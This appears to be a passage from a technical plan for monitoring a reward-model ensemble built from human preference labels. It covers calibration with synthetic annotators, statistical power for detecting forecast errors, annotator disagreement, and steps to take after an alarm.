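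Full SBC takes a lot of compute here because each synthetic annotator needs 50 updates. Fifty annotators are enough to find gross errors in the ensemble, and their 2,500 updates take about 50 minutes on 50 processors if each update takes a minute. The team should also measure how much the forecasts change when it retrains on the same data with a new random seed.

After every answer, the team records the forecast, the annotator, the time and which reply appeared on the left. The e-value treats each batch as one observation.

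Every 1,000 labels, the team scores the new held-out answers by type of prompt and runs MCMC on the last layer as a partial refit. For forecasts near 0.9, the team can detect an error of about 7.5 percentage points 80% of the time with 100 independent held-out answers, and an error of 3.4 points with all 500. The answers are less independent when annotators answer many questions, so the smallest errors the team can reliably detect are larger than these figures.

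The repeats help separate noise from differences between people. If, with 100 repeats of each kind, annotators contradict their own earlier answers 18% of the time and each other's answers 30% of the time, the gap is about two standard errors. That would suggest that the annotators want different things. The model would then need separate reward functions for different groups, because treating the disagreement as extra noise would average their preferences together.

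After an alarm, the team can keep labelling but switch to random comparisons. It then refits with a larger ensemble that includes members built on a different pre-trained model, because members that share a pre-trained model may make the same mistakes. If the forecasts stay the same, the team looks for annotators, prompt types or dates that account for most of the errors. After any repair, it collects new held-out pairs.
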